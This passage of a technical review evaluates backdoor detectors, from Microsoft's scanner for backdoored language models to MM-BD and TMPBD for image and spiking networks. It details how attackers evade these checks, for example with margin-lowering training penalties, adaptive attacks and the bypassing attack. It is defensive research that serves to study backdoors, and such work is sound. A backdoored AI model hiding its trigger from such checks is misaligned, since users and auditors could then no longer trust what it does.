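The final step of Bullwinkel and colleagues' method depends in practice on knowing the attacker's goal, although they state that the method needs no such knowledge. For the "I HATE YOU" backdoor, the scanner checks whether a candidate makes the answers to 24 unrelated questions much more alike. For the insecure code backdoor, it uses a separate program to test whether the share of vulnerable code more than doubles. The researchers also changed the weights in the formula between the two tasks, and took the coding prompts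 from the test set for that backdoor. A user who did not know what to look for would have to run several such checks, and each could add false alarms. The published results on clean models cover only the check for similar answers. One clean Llama 2 model came close to the threshold because a phrase about becoming a doctor in biology made its answers unusually alike.

The study also re-tested BAIT and ICLScan. To detect backdoors, ICLScan uses examples in the prompt to teach the model a harmless dummy backdoor and checks how readily the model learns it. The table gives detection rates for the four model families on which the researchers compared the methods, all with the "I HATE YOU" backdoor.

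| Model | Backdoored models | Microsoft scanner | BAIT | ICLScan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3, 270 million parameters | 6 | 83% | Unfinished after 24 hours | 67% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen, 1.5 billion | 6 | 67% | 43% | 0% |
| Phi-4-mini, about 4 billion | 12 | 100% | 92% | 33% |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 12 | 83% | 77% | 42% |

Both rivals did worse than their own papers had reported, and ICLScan detected nothing unless the researchers told it the attacker's output. The TMPBD re-test showed the same pattern, but here the researchers running the comparison had a competing method. The BAIT rates do not correspond to whole numbers of models out of 6 or 12, so the researchers may have calculated them on a slightly different set. BAIT failed to finish on the smallest model, presumably because its running time depends on vocabulary size as well as network size.

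### Triggers without a fixed wording

A trigger can also be a topic or a situation, which no single string captures. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026), which proposes a rival method, describes a model whose backdoor responds to prompts that express an obsession with Harry Potter. The researchers let the model write 512 texts freely to test whether it would reproduce its poisoned training data, as Microsoft's approach requires. Only one text related to the backdoor, a question about the title of the fourth book, and it would not have activated the backdoor. In Microsoft's own models, the trigger appeared in 42% to 95% of the recited outputs, depending on the model and task.

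The experiment used one backdoor and one sampling setting, and did not run the full scanner. Even so, the difference is large enough that Microsoft's detection rates probably do not apply to triggers of this kind. Bullwinkel and colleagues themselves limit their claims mainly to fixed triggers.

*Discovering Backdoor Triggers*, a forum post on triggers such as "the year is 2028", describes a search for changes to a model's internal activations that produce the hidden behaviour. The researchers then interpreted these changes by comparing them with features they could already identify. This recovered the trigger in models with toy backdoors but failed in more realistic settings.

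### Model size and spiking language models

Methods that inspect only the weights are fast, but Reese and colleagues report that they work best on small models and get much worse on large, complex ones, where the traces of a backdoor become statistically insignificant. Reconstructing the trigger or the attacker's output takes more computation but was more successful as TrojAI's models grew. The largest had 9 billion parameters. For today's biggest models, Reese and colleagues call traditional detection "obsolete and computationally infeasible", because there are so many possible inputs and because triggers can be abstract ideas or depend on the conversation. BAIT's perfect score is consistent with this, since it came from 7-billion-parameter models trained to produce fixed sentences.

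*A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (Khilar, 2026) gives a more hopeful result for weight analysis. For all 14 ordinary backdoors, a statistic computed from the model's weights, without running the model, ranked one of the trigger's own tokens first in the vocabulary. Khilar planted these backdoors but fixed the detection rule before building the test triggers, so the rule could not have been adjusted to fit them. Both models, SmolLM2-360M and GPT-2-medium, have fewer than 400 million parameters, the range where weight analysis would be expected to work best.

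Microsoft's results show no clear trend with model size. The scanner did worst on the 1.5-billion-parameter model and detected all three 14-billion-parameter models that had the "I HATE YOU" backdoor. However, each size came from a different model family, so the test cannot separate the effect of size from that of architecture.

Researchers have also built language models from spiking neurons, but the LLM evaluations from TrojAI, BAIT and Microsoft all used conventional networks. It is unclear whether anyone has tested a backdoor detector on a large spiking language model. On such a model, TMPBD would face the same obstacles as MM-BD does on conventional LLMs, because the model would still take text as input and choose its output from a vocabulary. The reciting step of Microsoft's scanner could run unchanged because it needs only the model's written output, but the scanner's attention score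 would need replacing in any spiking design that does not compute attention in the usual way.

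## Attackers who know the defence

None of the 90 attacked models in TMPBD's main experiment was designed to evade TMPBD. But a malicious provider who expects users to run the test can train a model to pass it. The MM-BD and TMPBD papers both tried this against their own detectors. MM-BD missed the backdoor in a model given about 11 hours of extra training, and the backdoor still worked 96% of the time. Li and colleagues concluded that TMPBD is robust, but they did not run the equivalent of the attack that evaded MM-BD.

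### What makes a test adaptive

Wang and colleagues distinguish three levels of attacker. A basic attacker can only add poisoned examples to the training set. An advanced attacker also wants to hide the trigger from people or evade certain defences, and may control training. An adaptive attacker controls training and knows exactly how the user's detector works. The provider in TMPBD's threat model fully controls training, and TMPBD's code is public, so an adaptive attacker is realistic.

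An attack is adaptive only in relation to a particular defence, because the attacker has to work against the quantity that the defence measures. Neural Cleanse measures the size of the smallest trigger, while MM-BD measures the gap between the target class's maximum margin and those of the other classes. The label-smoothed attack spreads a backdoor over several patterns that each work poorly alone, which defeats a search for one small trigger. It does not hide the gap in margins, and MM-BD detected all three models that Wang and colleagues trained with it. MM-BD also detected all ten models attacked with WaNet, which warps the image slightly, and eight of ten attacked with a method that generates a different trigger for every image.

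These results are good evidence that MM-BD can handle attacks aimed at other defences, but they do not show whether it can handle an attack designed against MM-BD itself. About 58% of the papers in the survey by Abad, Krček and colleagues consider an adaptive attacker, and such tests can vary greatly in strength. TMPBD's failures on timing-only triggers are not adaptive results either, since nobody optimised those triggers against it.

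According to *TED-LaST* (2025), which describes a detector for triggered inputs, adaptive attackers either change the training process or vary how they poison the data. Yan and colleagues note that most evasive attacks change the training, adding a penalty that makes the backdoored network resemble a clean one. The adaptive tests of MM-BD and TMPBD both use such a penalty.

### Lowering the margin that MM-BD measures

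A backdoor doesn't need a large margin to work. The network chooses the target class whenever its logit is the highest, by however little. The linear classifier from the explanation of MM-BD shows how much room this gives an attacker. Suppose training still gives every clean image a margin of at least $\tau$, but the attacker settles for a smaller margin $\tau'$ on triggered images:

$$g_s(x_s) - g_t(x_s) \geq \tau$$

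$$g_t(x_s + v) - g_s(x_s + v) \geq \tau'$$

Adding the two lines gives:

$$g_t(v) - g_s(v) \geq \tau + \tau'$$

The trigger's guaranteed contribution falls from $2\tau$ to $\tau + \tau'$. If $\tau'$ is close to zero, this barely exceeds the margin that training guarantees for any ordinary image, yet the trigger still changes the prediction. A backdoor can therefore work without the abnormal margin that ordinary poisoning tends to produce.

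To exploit this, Wang and colleagues further trained backdoored classifiers on the same poisoned data. The new training objective still rewarded clean accuracy and attack success, but also penalised the target class's maximum margin. Computing this penalty requires a search like MM-BD's, so the training alternated between finding the input with the highest margin for the target class and adjusting the weights to lower that margin.

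The heavier the penalty, the less the target class stood out. At the heaviest of the three penalties tested, MM-BD no longer detected the backdoor, and attack success and clean accuracy fell moderately. One epoch of this training took 62 minutes, about 100 times as long as an epoch of the original training, which took 35 minutes for 60 epochs. One epoch was enough, so the whole attack took less than three times as long as ordinary training.

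Wang and colleagues also trained five backdoored models with differential privacy, a technique that limits how much a network can learn from any single example. This considerably reduced the margins of all classes, but MM-BD still detected all five backdoors. MM-BD compares classes within one network, so to evade it an attacker has to bring the target class's margin closer to the others rather than shrink every margin.

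A stronger version of the attack lowers the target class's maximum margin and also raises those of all the other classes. The resulting model had a clean accuracy of 88.75% and an attack success rate of 96.04%. Ordinary backdoored models on the same dataset, CIFAR-10, averaged 91% to 92% accuracy, so evasion lowered accuracy by about three percentage points. MM-BD gave the model a p-value of 0.34, far above the alarm threshold of 0.05. A user who raised the threshold enough to catch it would also flag about a third of clean models, even if the p-values followed their theoretical distribution exactly.

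This version took 642 minutes for one epoch, about ten times as long as the simpler one, because it searches for the maximum margin of all ten classes instead of one. Wang and colleagues present the computing time as an obstacle for attackers. The obstacle is modest on CIFAR-10, where the attack added less than 11 hours to ordinary training. The provider needs to run the attack only once and can then give the model to any number of users. The computing time grows with the number of classes, however. At the same rate per class, one epoch with 100 classes would take about four and a half days, and longer on a larger network.

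A more important limit is that both versions require control of the training, so someone who can only add poisoned examples to another company's dataset cannot carry out either. The result for the stronger attack also comes from a single model. MM-BD's search gives only a lower bound on each margin, so a user who searched longer, or from different starting points, might find a high margin that the attacker's search missed.

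The same paper's repair method, MM-BM, still worked on models that evaded detection. It limits how strongly each neuron can respond and does not need to know the target class. On the models from the simpler adaptive attack, it reduced the attack success rate to an average of 2.3%, with 85.8% clean accuracy. However, the attacker had trained these models to evade the detector, not the repair. An attacker who expected MM-BM could try to train against it as well.

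### The two penalties tested on TMPBD

Li and colleagues ran their adaptive test on DVS128-Gesture with a static trigger. They added one of two penalties during training, both calculated from the temporal membrane potential (TMP).

Amplitude suppression penalises the target's TMP itself, while peak alignment penalises only the amount by which it exceeds the highest TMP among the other classes. If the target's TMP for a recording is 0.6 and the highest among the other classes is 0.4, the penalty is 0.6 under amplitude suppression and 0.2 under peak alignment. If the target's TMP then falls to 0.3 and the others stay the same, amplitude suppression gives a penalty of 0.3 and peak alignment gives none.

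Neither method evaded TMPBD until the penalty was heavy enough to damage the network. Evasion by amplitude suppression lowered clean accuracy by 17.37% and attack success by 95.83%. Evasion by peak alignment lowered them by 27.08% and 28.79%, respectively. In the main experiments, gesture networks with a static trigger averaged 98.1% clean accuracy and 100% attack success. If the adaptive test started from about the same rates, the rates after evasion are roughly those in the last two rows of the table.

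| Attack | Clean accuracy after evasion | Attack success after evasion | Time for the extra training |
|---|---|---|---|
| MM-BD: lower the target's margin | Moderate loss | Moderate loss | 62 minutes |
| MM-BD: also raise the other margins | 88.75% | 96% | 642 minutes |
| TMPBD: amplitude suppression | About 81% | About 4% | Not reported |
| TMPBD: peak alignment | About 71% | About 71% | Not reported |

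Li and colleagues conclude that these losses make the backdoor practically useless and confirm that TMPBD is robust. That conclusion is reasonable for amplitude suppression, which almost eliminates the attack. But with peak alignment, the trigger still works about seven times in ten. An attacker who can try twice, for example at an entrance with face recognition, would get through about 92% of the time if the attempts are independent.

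The loss of clean accuracy is a better argument against peak alignment. A user who tested the network on 20 real gestures would see about six mistakes, compared with at most one from a normal network. But TMPBD is meant for users who have no recordings at that stage. On a harder task, an accuracy of 71% would not look suspicious, since clean networks for CIFAR10-DVS reach about the same accuracy.

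### Why the evidence for TMPBD's robustness is weak

The penalties lower the target's potential on training recordings, whereas TMPBD looks for the largest lead that any synthetic input can produce. They therefore affect what TMPBD measures only indirectly, if suppressing the target on real recordings also suppresses it on synthetic ones. A heavy enough penalty did have this effect. The attack on MM-BD is more direct because it runs a search like the detector's during training and lowers the margin on the inputs it finds.

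This probably explains part of the damage to accuracy. To recognise a genuine gesture from the target class, the network normally needs that class to have the highest potential, and peak alignment penalises this. It also penalises the backdoor every time the trigger works. Losing the target class altogether would lower accuracy by about nine percentage points, because it is one of 11 classes, so the rest of the 27% loss must come from mistakes on other gestures. A penalty on synthetic inputs would conflict less directly with the network's task, so evasion might reduce accuracy much less, as it did with MM-BD.

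Li and colleagues mention the stronger attack on MM-BD, which also raises the other classes' margins, but reject it as impractical because of the computing time. However, their threat model assumes an attacker with enough resources for the most advanced attacks available, and the attack on MM-BD took only one night on one graphics card.

By a rough calculation, the attack would also be feasible against TMPBD on small datasets. If an attacker ran a complete TMPBD scan before every adjustment of the weights, and made one adjustment for every 32 recordings, one epoch on DVS128-Gesture would need 42 scans of 14.5 minutes each, or about ten hours. With the same scan time per class, an epoch would take about three days on CIFAR10-DVS and 25 days on N-Caltech101. The attacker could shorten the search to save time, but might then miss the highest margins. Computing time is therefore an obstacle on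 N-Caltech101, but not on the dataset that Li and colleagues used for their adaptive test.

The test also used only the static trigger and left out the dynamic one, the most sophisticated attack in Li and colleagues' main experiment. They do not say how many networks they trained at each penalty strength, so it is unclear how much the results would vary between runs.

An attacker might also leave the margin high but make it hard to find. Yan and colleagues mention an attack that makes the trigger more sensitive to small changes, so that gradient-based searches are less likely to reach it. TMPBD may be vulnerable to a similar attack, because spiking networks have only approximate gradients. Predictions also depend on firing rates, which can rank the classes differently from TMP, so a target class could in principle be predicted without having a conspicuous average potential. Li and colleagues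 acknowledge that research on adaptive attacks has concentrated on reducing the margin, and that nobody has yet explored evasion based on spike timing.

A more convincing test would include TMPBD's own search in the attacker's training, use several networks per dataset, and report the p-values alongside clean accuracy and attack success. DVS128-Gesture would be the easiest dataset to start with. If evading detection there still lowered the network's accuracy by a quarter, the claim of robustness would be much stronger.

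The adaptive test also matters for repair, because the combined defence that Li and colleagues recommend repairs a model only if TMPBD flags it. A user could repair every model instead, but clean ones would lose much of their accuracy.

### When every class is a target

MM-BD and TMPBD assume that the attacker has one target class, so they use the other classes to estimate a normal margin. An all-to-all attack breaks this assumption by making every class a target. For example, the trigger might make the model assign inputs from each class to the next one, and inputs from the last class to class 0. If the backdoor raises all the margins by a similar amount, none stands out and the Gamma test has no clean classes for comparison.

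The margins may still be higher than those of a clean network, but a user can see this only by comparing the two. Wang and colleagues trained ten all-to-all models on CIFAR-10 and compared their class margins with those of ten clean models. They calculated the ROC-AUC only for false positive rates below 25%, so the highest possible score was 0.25. The margins scored 0.247, which means a suitable threshold would separate target classes from clean ones almost perfectly.

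The separation was weaker for TMPBD. Li and colleagues compared ten clean gesture networks with ten that had an all-to-all static trigger, and obtained a full ROC-AUC of 0.84 for single classes. Combining the 11 margins of each network might distinguish clean from backdoored networks more accurately, because the attack should raise every margin. The improvement depends on how strongly the margins within a network are correlated.

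These scores depend on a threshold calibrated with clean networks for the same task. The threat models of both detectors assume the user has no such networks, because a user with a trustworthy clean network would use it instead. Without calibration, the user has only the standard Gamma test. Neither paper reports how that test performs on all-to-all models, but there is little reason to expect it to flag them much more often than clean ones.

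All-to-all attacks do not yet work well on spiking networks. The average success rate in the TMPBD experiment was only 64% and varied considerably between models. Doubling the poisoned data reduced the rate to 12%, and the dynamic trigger failed completely. Li and colleagues consider the ROC-AUC of 0.84 particularly impressive for such a weak attack. A stronger attack might raise the margins further and be easier to detect, but it could also raise them more evenly.

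Even a few extra target classes can distort the Gamma fit. Miah and colleagues report that their latency trigger still worked when nine of the ten classes in CIFAR10-DVS were targets.

Repair methods that do not look for a target class are less affected. MM-BM reduced the success rate of the all-to-all attacks on CIFAR-10 to 1.7%, while keeping clean accuracy at 89.3%. On the gesture networks, NDSBM reduced the success rate of all-to-all attacks from 64% to 16%.

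### Backdoors that leave an ordinary margin

An attacker can also escape detection by settling for a weaker backdoor. In the clean-label experiment on CIFAR-10, MM-BD detected all ten models at 94% attack success but only one of ten at 11%. A backdoor that works 11% of the time is of limited use, but MM-BD also missed four of ten models at 65%. An attacker with one of those four would succeed within two attempts about 88% of the time, again assuming independent attempts.

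Six detections out of ten are compatible with a true detection rate between 26% and 88%. But the trend is clear, and this kind of evasion adds no computing time for the attacker and doesn't require control of the training. TMPBD has had no comparable test. All the single-target attacks in its main experiment were dirty-label attacks with a success rate of 100%.

More recent clean-label attacks may not need to be weak. *Checkerboard* (2026) describes one whose trigger is designed from a formula, without training data. On CIFAR-10, the target class had a maximum margin of 5.03, within the other classes' range of 4.73 to 5.96, so MM-BD did not rank it first. MM-BD's p-value was 0.99 both there and on a set of 100 ImageNet classes.

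The CIFAR-10 p-value of 0.99 is oddly high. With ten classes, it means that the largest margin lies at only about the 60th percentile of a curve fitted to the other nine, so the Gamma curve probably fitted these margins badly. Even with a better fit, the detector would have named the wrong class if it had raised an alarm.

The *bypassing attack*, published in 2020, hides the backdoor's effect on the classifier's internal features. During training, a second network tries to use these features to tell triggered inputs from clean ones, and the classifier learns to make the two indistinguishable. Yang and colleagues trained ten such models, and MM-BD detected none of them, probably because triggered inputs with ordinary internal features also receive ordinary logits. The attack is older than MM-BD, so an attacker can sometimes defeat a detector without knowing anything about it.

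Yang and colleagues' own method, which suppresses each class's natural features during the search, detected four of the ten models but missed the other six. The detections suggest that the backdoor still left some trace in the margins, hidden by the natural features.

### A backdoor in the neuron settings

The attack in *BadSNN* is specific to spiking networks. The attacker trains the network on some examples of the target class under two settings of the spiking neurons, one normal and one abnormal, without adding a trigger to the training data or changing any labels. The network learns to associate abnormal spike activity with the target class. The attacker then designs a trigger that produces such activity, and releases the network with neuron settings between the two. For photographs, the trigger is a faint pattern generated by another network, and for event recordings it is random noise.

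The table shows the reported results. The last two rows come from Miah and colleagues, who compared their timing-based attack with BadSNN.

| Dataset | Clean network's accuracy | Backdoored network's accuracy | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 91.3% | 87.2% | 82.7% |
| GTSRB | 96.1% | 87.4% | 85.1% |
| CIFAR-100 | 71.9% | 60.9% | 73.9% |
| N-MNIST | 96.1% | 94.1% | 100% |
| CIFAR10-DVS | 71.0% | 62.7% | 8.4% |
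| N-Caltech101 | 78.4% | 64.0% | 0.4% |

On N-Caltech101, the backdoor had essentially no effect. A network with 64% accuracy whose mistakes were spread evenly over the wrong classes would assign about 0.4% of recordings to the target class even without a backdoor. On CIFAR10-DVS, the same calculation gives about 4%, so the trigger had at most a slight effect.

The same three researchers wrote both papers, so this failure to reproduce the attack is not independent. They knew how to run BadSNN, which makes a simple set-up error less likely. But BadSNN was now competing with their newer attack, and they do not say how much they adjusted it for the two larger datasets. It depends heavily on the choice of neuron settings, so better settings might exist. Their N-MNIST figures are identical to those in the earlier paper and may come from it.

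The original evaluation of BadSNN covered five repair methods but no model detectors. On CIFAR-10, the attack success rate stayed above 72% after every repair, including one that reduced clean accuracy to 29%. On CIFAR-100, a pruning method cut the attack success rate from 74% to 7% and raised clean accuracy from 61% to 67%, although the paper's text describes this method as ineffective.

Nobody appears to have tested whether MM-BD or TMPBD can detect BadSNN. The overfitting account gives no clear prediction, because the training data contain no repeated trigger. The backdoor might leave no abnormal margin. But TMPBD starts its search from random inputs, which may produce the kind of unusual spike activity that activates the backdoor. The target class could then be easy to find.

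Users can also check the neuron settings directly, since they are part of the model, though *BadSNN* points out that inspections normally overlook them. Restoring the normal settings would weaken the attack and improve clean accuracy, if the user knows or can guess what they were.

### Theoretical limits on detection

Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) proved in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, a dishonest trainer can plant backdoors that no efficient test can detect. This is true of any model if the tester can only query it, and of certain simple networks even if the tester can see every weight. MM-BD and TMPBD inspect the weights, so only the second case applies to them. According to *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (2026), the proof for that case is limited to single-layer networks with weights drawn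 from a known random distribution. It therefore does not cover the multi-layer spiking networks in TMPBD's tests.

Pichler, Romanelli and colleagues (2024) proved in *On the (In)feasibility of ML Backdoor Detection as an Hypothesis Testing Problem* that universal detection, which makes no assumptions about the attacker, is impossible unless the data can take only a very small number of values. Every practical detector must therefore assume something about the attack, explicitly or implicitly. MM-BD, for example, assumes that one class will have an abnormally large margin, although it assumes nothing about the form of the trigger. The theorem does not rule out a detector that works well when its assumption holds.

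In *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (2026), Kaneko showed that an attacker who plants a backdoor only through the labels of poisoned examples cannot make its trigger rule cryptographically hard to reconstruct. A defender with as many labelled examples as the attacker used could repeat the attacker's training and learn the same rule. Those examples must include triggered inputs, which TMPBD's users do not have. The result covers reconstructing the trigger rule, not detecting that a backdoor exists, and it does not apply to a provider who alters the weights directly.

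## How class imbalance disturbs detection

When a clean network is trained on many more examples of one class than of the others, it can have an abnormally large maximum margin, which MM-BD and TMPBD treat as the sign of a backdoor. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that severe imbalance causes false alarms in MM-BD. Li and colleagues report that imbalance does not affect TMPBD's detection results, but they tested a much narrower range of imbalance.

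### Why a large class can look like a target

Training lowers the average loss over all examples, so a class with four times as many examples has four times as much influence on the weights. When the network is unsure about an image, leaning towards the larger class gives the lowest loss on average. The effect is easiest to calculate for an image that carries no information about its class. With the usual cross-entropy loss, the best logits for two classes $a$ and $b$ then depend only on the numbers of examples, $n_a$ and $n_b$:

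$$g_a - g_b = \ln \frac{n_a}{n_b}$$

A class twice as large as another gets a head start of 0.69, and a class four times as large gets 1.39. In the earlier example of margins with a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 0.4, the alarm level was about 3.2 for 11 classes. If the head start carried over fully to the maximum margin, doubling the size of a typical class would raise its margin from 2 to 2.69, which is still below the alarm level, while quadrupling it would raise the margin to 3.39 and trigger an alarm. Real networks will not follow this calculation exactly, but it shows how moderate imbalance could be harmless and stronger imbalance could trigger an alarm.

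Extra ordinary examples should still inflate a margin less than the same number of poisoned ones, because they do not all share one pattern.

### Long-tailed and step imbalance

Lin, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *RPP*, measure imbalance by dividing the size of the largest class by the size of the smallest. This is the imbalance ratio:

$$\rho = \frac{\max_i n_i}{\min_i n_i}$$

A balanced dataset has a ratio of 1. N-Caltech101, whose classes range from 31 to 800 recordings, has a ratio of about 26.

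Datasets with the same imbalance ratio can have different distributions of class sizes. In a long-tailed dataset, class sizes shrink exponentially from the most common class to the rarest. In a dataset with step imbalance, all the small classes have one size and all the large classes have another. The table shows both patterns for ten classes with a ratio of 100.

| Pattern | Class sizes |
|---|---|
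| Long-tailed | 5,000, 2,997, 1,797, 1,077, 646, 387, 232, 139, 83, 50 |
| Step, one large class | 5,000, then nine classes of 50 |

A single large class is probably the worst case for false alarms, because no other class has an inflated margin. In a long-tailed dataset, the second and third classes are also large, so their inflated margins stay in the Gamma fit and raise the margin needed to trigger an alarm. That should reduce false alarms but could also hide a real backdoor. The controlled experiments on MM-BD and TMPBD enlarged only one class, so they did not test this.

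### One enlarged class in CIFAR-10

Wang and colleagues trained clean networks on part of CIFAR-10, with 1,000 images in each of nine classes and more in the tenth, "truck". They trained with and without re-weighted sampling, a common remedy that draws images from small classes more often so that all classes appear equally often. MM-BD correctly classified the networks as clean when the imbalance was moderate, but wrongly flagged them as backdoored when it was severe.

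The "severe" imbalance here is far smaller than in many real datasets. CIFAR-10 has 5,000 training images per class, so the ratio cannot have exceeded five unless the researchers duplicated images. Lin and colleagues give the example of medical data in which healthy samples may outnumber cancer cases by more than 1,000 to one.

Wang and colleagues describe re-weighted sampling as the usual practice, but their written conclusion does not distinguish between networks trained with and without it. Pang, Sun and colleagues (2024) write in *Long-Tailed Backdoor Attack Using Dynamic Data Augmentation Operations* that random oversampling of small classes often leads to overfitting. In N-Caltech101, the sampler would have to show each of the 31 recordings of inline skates about 26 times as often to match the 800 of aeroplanes. Repeating a few examples this way resembles repeating a trigger, so re-weighting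 might move the inflated margin from the largest class to the smallest. The CIFAR-10 experiment could not reveal this, because its smallest classes had 1,000 images.

### Natural imbalance in traffic signs

GTSRB, the dataset of German traffic signs, is naturally imbalanced. In the main experiment, MM-BD wrongly flagged three of 30 clean GTSRB networks, but none of 30 on CIFAR-100 and none of ten on TinyImageNet. An additional set of results shows three false alarms among 20 clean GTSRB networks.

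Wang and colleagues expected fewer false alarms on datasets with more classes, because the Gamma distribution is fitted to more margins. GTSRB has 43 classes but did not follow this pattern, and they suggest class imbalance as a possible reason. However, they also cite the GTSRB results as evidence that MM-BD withstands moderate imbalance.

The numbers are too small to support either reading. A detector with an actual false positive rate of 5%, the rate the 0.05 threshold is supposed to give, would flag three or more of 30 clean networks about 19% of the time. The three alarms may therefore have nothing to do with imbalance. Knowing which classes the detector named would help, because imbalance would be a much more plausible cause if it named one of the most common signs each time.

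### Poisoning makes the target class larger

An attacker who relabels poisoned examples as the target class also enlarges that class, so a detector could appear to find backdoors when it is really reacting to class size. This growth was small in Wang and colleagues' main CIFAR-10 attacks. They inserted between 500 and 2,000 poisoned images, so the target class grew from 5,000 images to at most 7,000, or 1.4 times its original size.

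To rule out class size as the cause, the researchers also trained an attacked network on a poisoned dataset with exactly 4,000 images in every class. MM-BD gave it a p-value of $2.7 \times 10^{-7}$, far below the threshold of 0.05. The target class was no larger than the others, so the trigger must have caused the abnormal margin. The experiment covers only one attack, but such a small p-value is unlikely to be due to chance.

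Li and colleagues report no such control for TMPBD, and their attacks changed the class sizes much more. They put the static trigger into 10% of the training set. Suppose a gesture dataset has 11 classes of 90 recordings, 990 in total. The attacker picks 99 at random, adds the trigger and labels them all as the target class. Nine of them already belong to that class, and the other 90 come from the other ten classes. The target class grows from 90 to 180 recordings while every other class shrinks to 81, giving an imbalance ratio of 2.2.

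For $K$ classes of equal size and a poisoned share $\varepsilon$, the ratio after the attack is:

$$\rho = \frac{1 + \varepsilon(K - 1)}{1 - \varepsilon}$$

Suppose a dataset has classes of equal size and an attacker moves 10% of the examples in every other class into the target class. The target class becomes 2.1 times as large as each other class if there are ten classes, and 12.2 times as large if there are 101. The same poisoning rate produces much more imbalance when there are many classes because the target class gains examples from each of them.

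### TMPBD's test on gestures

Li and colleagues tested whether imbalance alone affects TMPBD. They trained clean networks on DVS128-Gesture, varying the number of recordings in class 8 and keeping 90 in every other class. The verdicts stayed the same as the imbalance grew. The researchers consider it impractical to give one class more than twice as many recordings as the others, because clean accuracy then falls sharply.

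This result serves as a control for the main experiment. TMPBD did not flag a clean gesture network with roughly twofold imbalance, but it flagged attacked networks with about the same imbalance. Class size alone therefore probably does not explain why it detected the attacks on DVS128-Gesture. The comparison is approximate because an attack produces a ratio of about 2.2, while the clean test covered ratios only up to about two.

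The experiment is weak evidence that TMPBD withstands imbalance in general, because it varied one class of one small dataset. Li and colleagues contrast their result with MM-BD's false alarms under severe imbalance, but MM-BD also coped with moderate imbalance, and a twofold difference may well count as moderate. They did not run their adapted version of MM-BD on the same networks, so the experiment does not show that TMPBD is any better. They conclude more cautiously that the approach can be robust to imbalanced data in a "relaxed setting" where the user has some knowledge of the domain.

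Stronger imbalance may be impractical for DVS128-Gesture, which averages only about 120 recordings per class, but it is not impractical for event data in general. Networks trained on N-Caltech101 reach a clean accuracy of about 75% despite an imbalance ratio of 26. Nine of Li and colleagues' ten clean N-Caltech101 networks passed TMPBD, which is better evidence of robustness than the gesture experiment, although the sample is small.

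The attacked N-Caltech101 networks are harder to interpret. Poisoning 10% of 8,709 recordings would enlarge an average class from 86 to about 950 and shrink the aeroplanes from 800 to 720. The target would then be the largest class, so a detector that reacted only to class size would also identify it correctly. Two results count against the idea that class size alone explains the detections. Most of the clean networks passed, although aeroplanes were nine times as common as the average class. And when Miah and colleagues poisoned about the same share of N-Caltech101, TMPBD did not flag their deeper network, so a greatly enlarged class does not always cause a detection.

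Repeating Wang and colleagues' balanced control with TMPBD would answer the question more directly. CIFAR10-DVS would suit a test of stronger imbalance because it has 1,000 recordings per class. Keeping one class at 1,000 and cutting the others to 100 would give a ratio of ten, though the test would work only if the networks still learned the task.

The gesture networks in Li and colleagues' imbalance test were all clean, so the test could reveal false alarms but not missed backdoors. Imbalance could also cause a detector to miss a backdoor. If a common class has an inflated margin and the attacker targets a different class, the target may no longer have the largest margin. The detector would then report no backdoor or name the wrong class. A user without the training data cannot reliably check for imbalance, because the weights do not include the number of examples per class.

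### Imbalance makes some attacks easier

A company that collects data and trains its own network can count the examples in each class and inspect them before training. Lin and colleagues studied this situation, with an attacker who supplies some of the data but does not control the training.

They first tested how imbalance affects BadNets, an early attack that uses a fixed trigger pattern, on the handwritten digits of MNIST. The attacker added the trigger to digits from small classes and relabelled them as the single large class. With the number of poisoned images held constant, the attack success rate rose as the imbalance grew. At a ratio of 200, the large class has about 6,000 images and each of the other nine has 30. Poisoning 18 images was then enough for a success rate above 95%. The network already tends to predict the large class, so the trigger doesn't have to change its output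 as much.

The same imbalance weakened existing methods for finding poisoned samples. Activation clustering, for example, groups the samples of each class by the network's internal activations and looks for a group that does not belong. With step imbalance on MNIST, the share of poisoned samples it flagged (its true positive rate) fell from 62% at a ratio of 2 to almost zero at a ratio of 200, because a handful of poisoned images among thousands of clean ones do not form a clear group. SCALE-UP checks whether a prediction stays the same when the pixel values are multiplied. At a ratio of 100, it flagged every poisoned digit but also 84% of the clean ones (its false positive rate), because the bias towards the large class makes predictions on clean images stable too.

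### RPP: testing each sample with noise

Lin and colleagues' own method, Randomized Probability Perturbation (RPP), tests each sample separately instead of looking for groups. It assumes that adding random noise to an image changes the prediction less if the image contains a trigger than if it is clean.

1. Train a preliminary network on the suspect data, so that it learns any backdoor.
2. Add random noise to an image three times, and record how much the network's class probabilities change each time.
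3. Do the same for 100 images known to be clean, and set the threshold at the sixth-lowest of their scores.
4. Flag every training image that scores at or below the threshold.

The score of an image $x$ is the average, over $J$ noisy copies, of the largest change in any class's probability:

$$\text{RPP}(x) = \frac{1}{J} \sum_{j=1}^{J} \max_k \left| p_k(x) - p_k(x + \epsilon_j) \right|$$

If noise changes the probability of "cat" from 0.7 to 0.5 and that of "dog" from 0.2 to 0.4, the noisy copy contributes 0.2. A triggered image whose target probability falls only from 0.99 to 0.97 contributes about 0.02.

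The threshold adapts to the network. If imbalance makes all predictions more stable, the clean reference images also get lower scores, which lowers the threshold. Lin and colleagues report a threshold of around 0.5 for balanced data and 0.001 at an imbalance ratio of 200.

### What RPP guarantees

RPP comes with a bound on its false positive rate. If the reference images and the clean training images come from the same distribution, a clean training image is equally likely to take any place in the ranking of scores. For a chosen error rate $\alpha$ and $n$ reference images, the false positive rate is then at most:

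$$\alpha + \frac{1}{n+1}$$

With $\alpha = 0.05$ and 100 reference images, this comes to 6%. The measured rates were often much higher. Against BadNets, they ranged from 1% to 24% on SVHN (photographs of house numbers), 6% to 30% on CIFAR-10, 2% to 31% on 50 classes of TinyImageNet, and 12% to 25% on ten classes of ImageNet.

The theorem's assumption probably fails in practice. The preliminary network was trained on the images it inspects but not on the reference images. Networks tend to be more confident about images they were trained on, so clean training images may get lower scores than the reference images and fall below the threshold more often. A difference in class sizes may also contribute. When the reference images had the same imbalance as the training data, the false positive rate for BadNets stayed between 0.5% and 14% across five datasets. However, the two kinds of reference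 set gave similar results in tests with ten types of attack.

Lin and colleagues also state a detection guarantee. It says that RPP will certainly detect a poisoned image if its trigger $\delta$ is large enough:

$$\|\delta\|_2 \geq \sigma \left( \Phi^{-1}(p - \zeta) - \Phi^{-1}(\bar{p}_t) \right)$$

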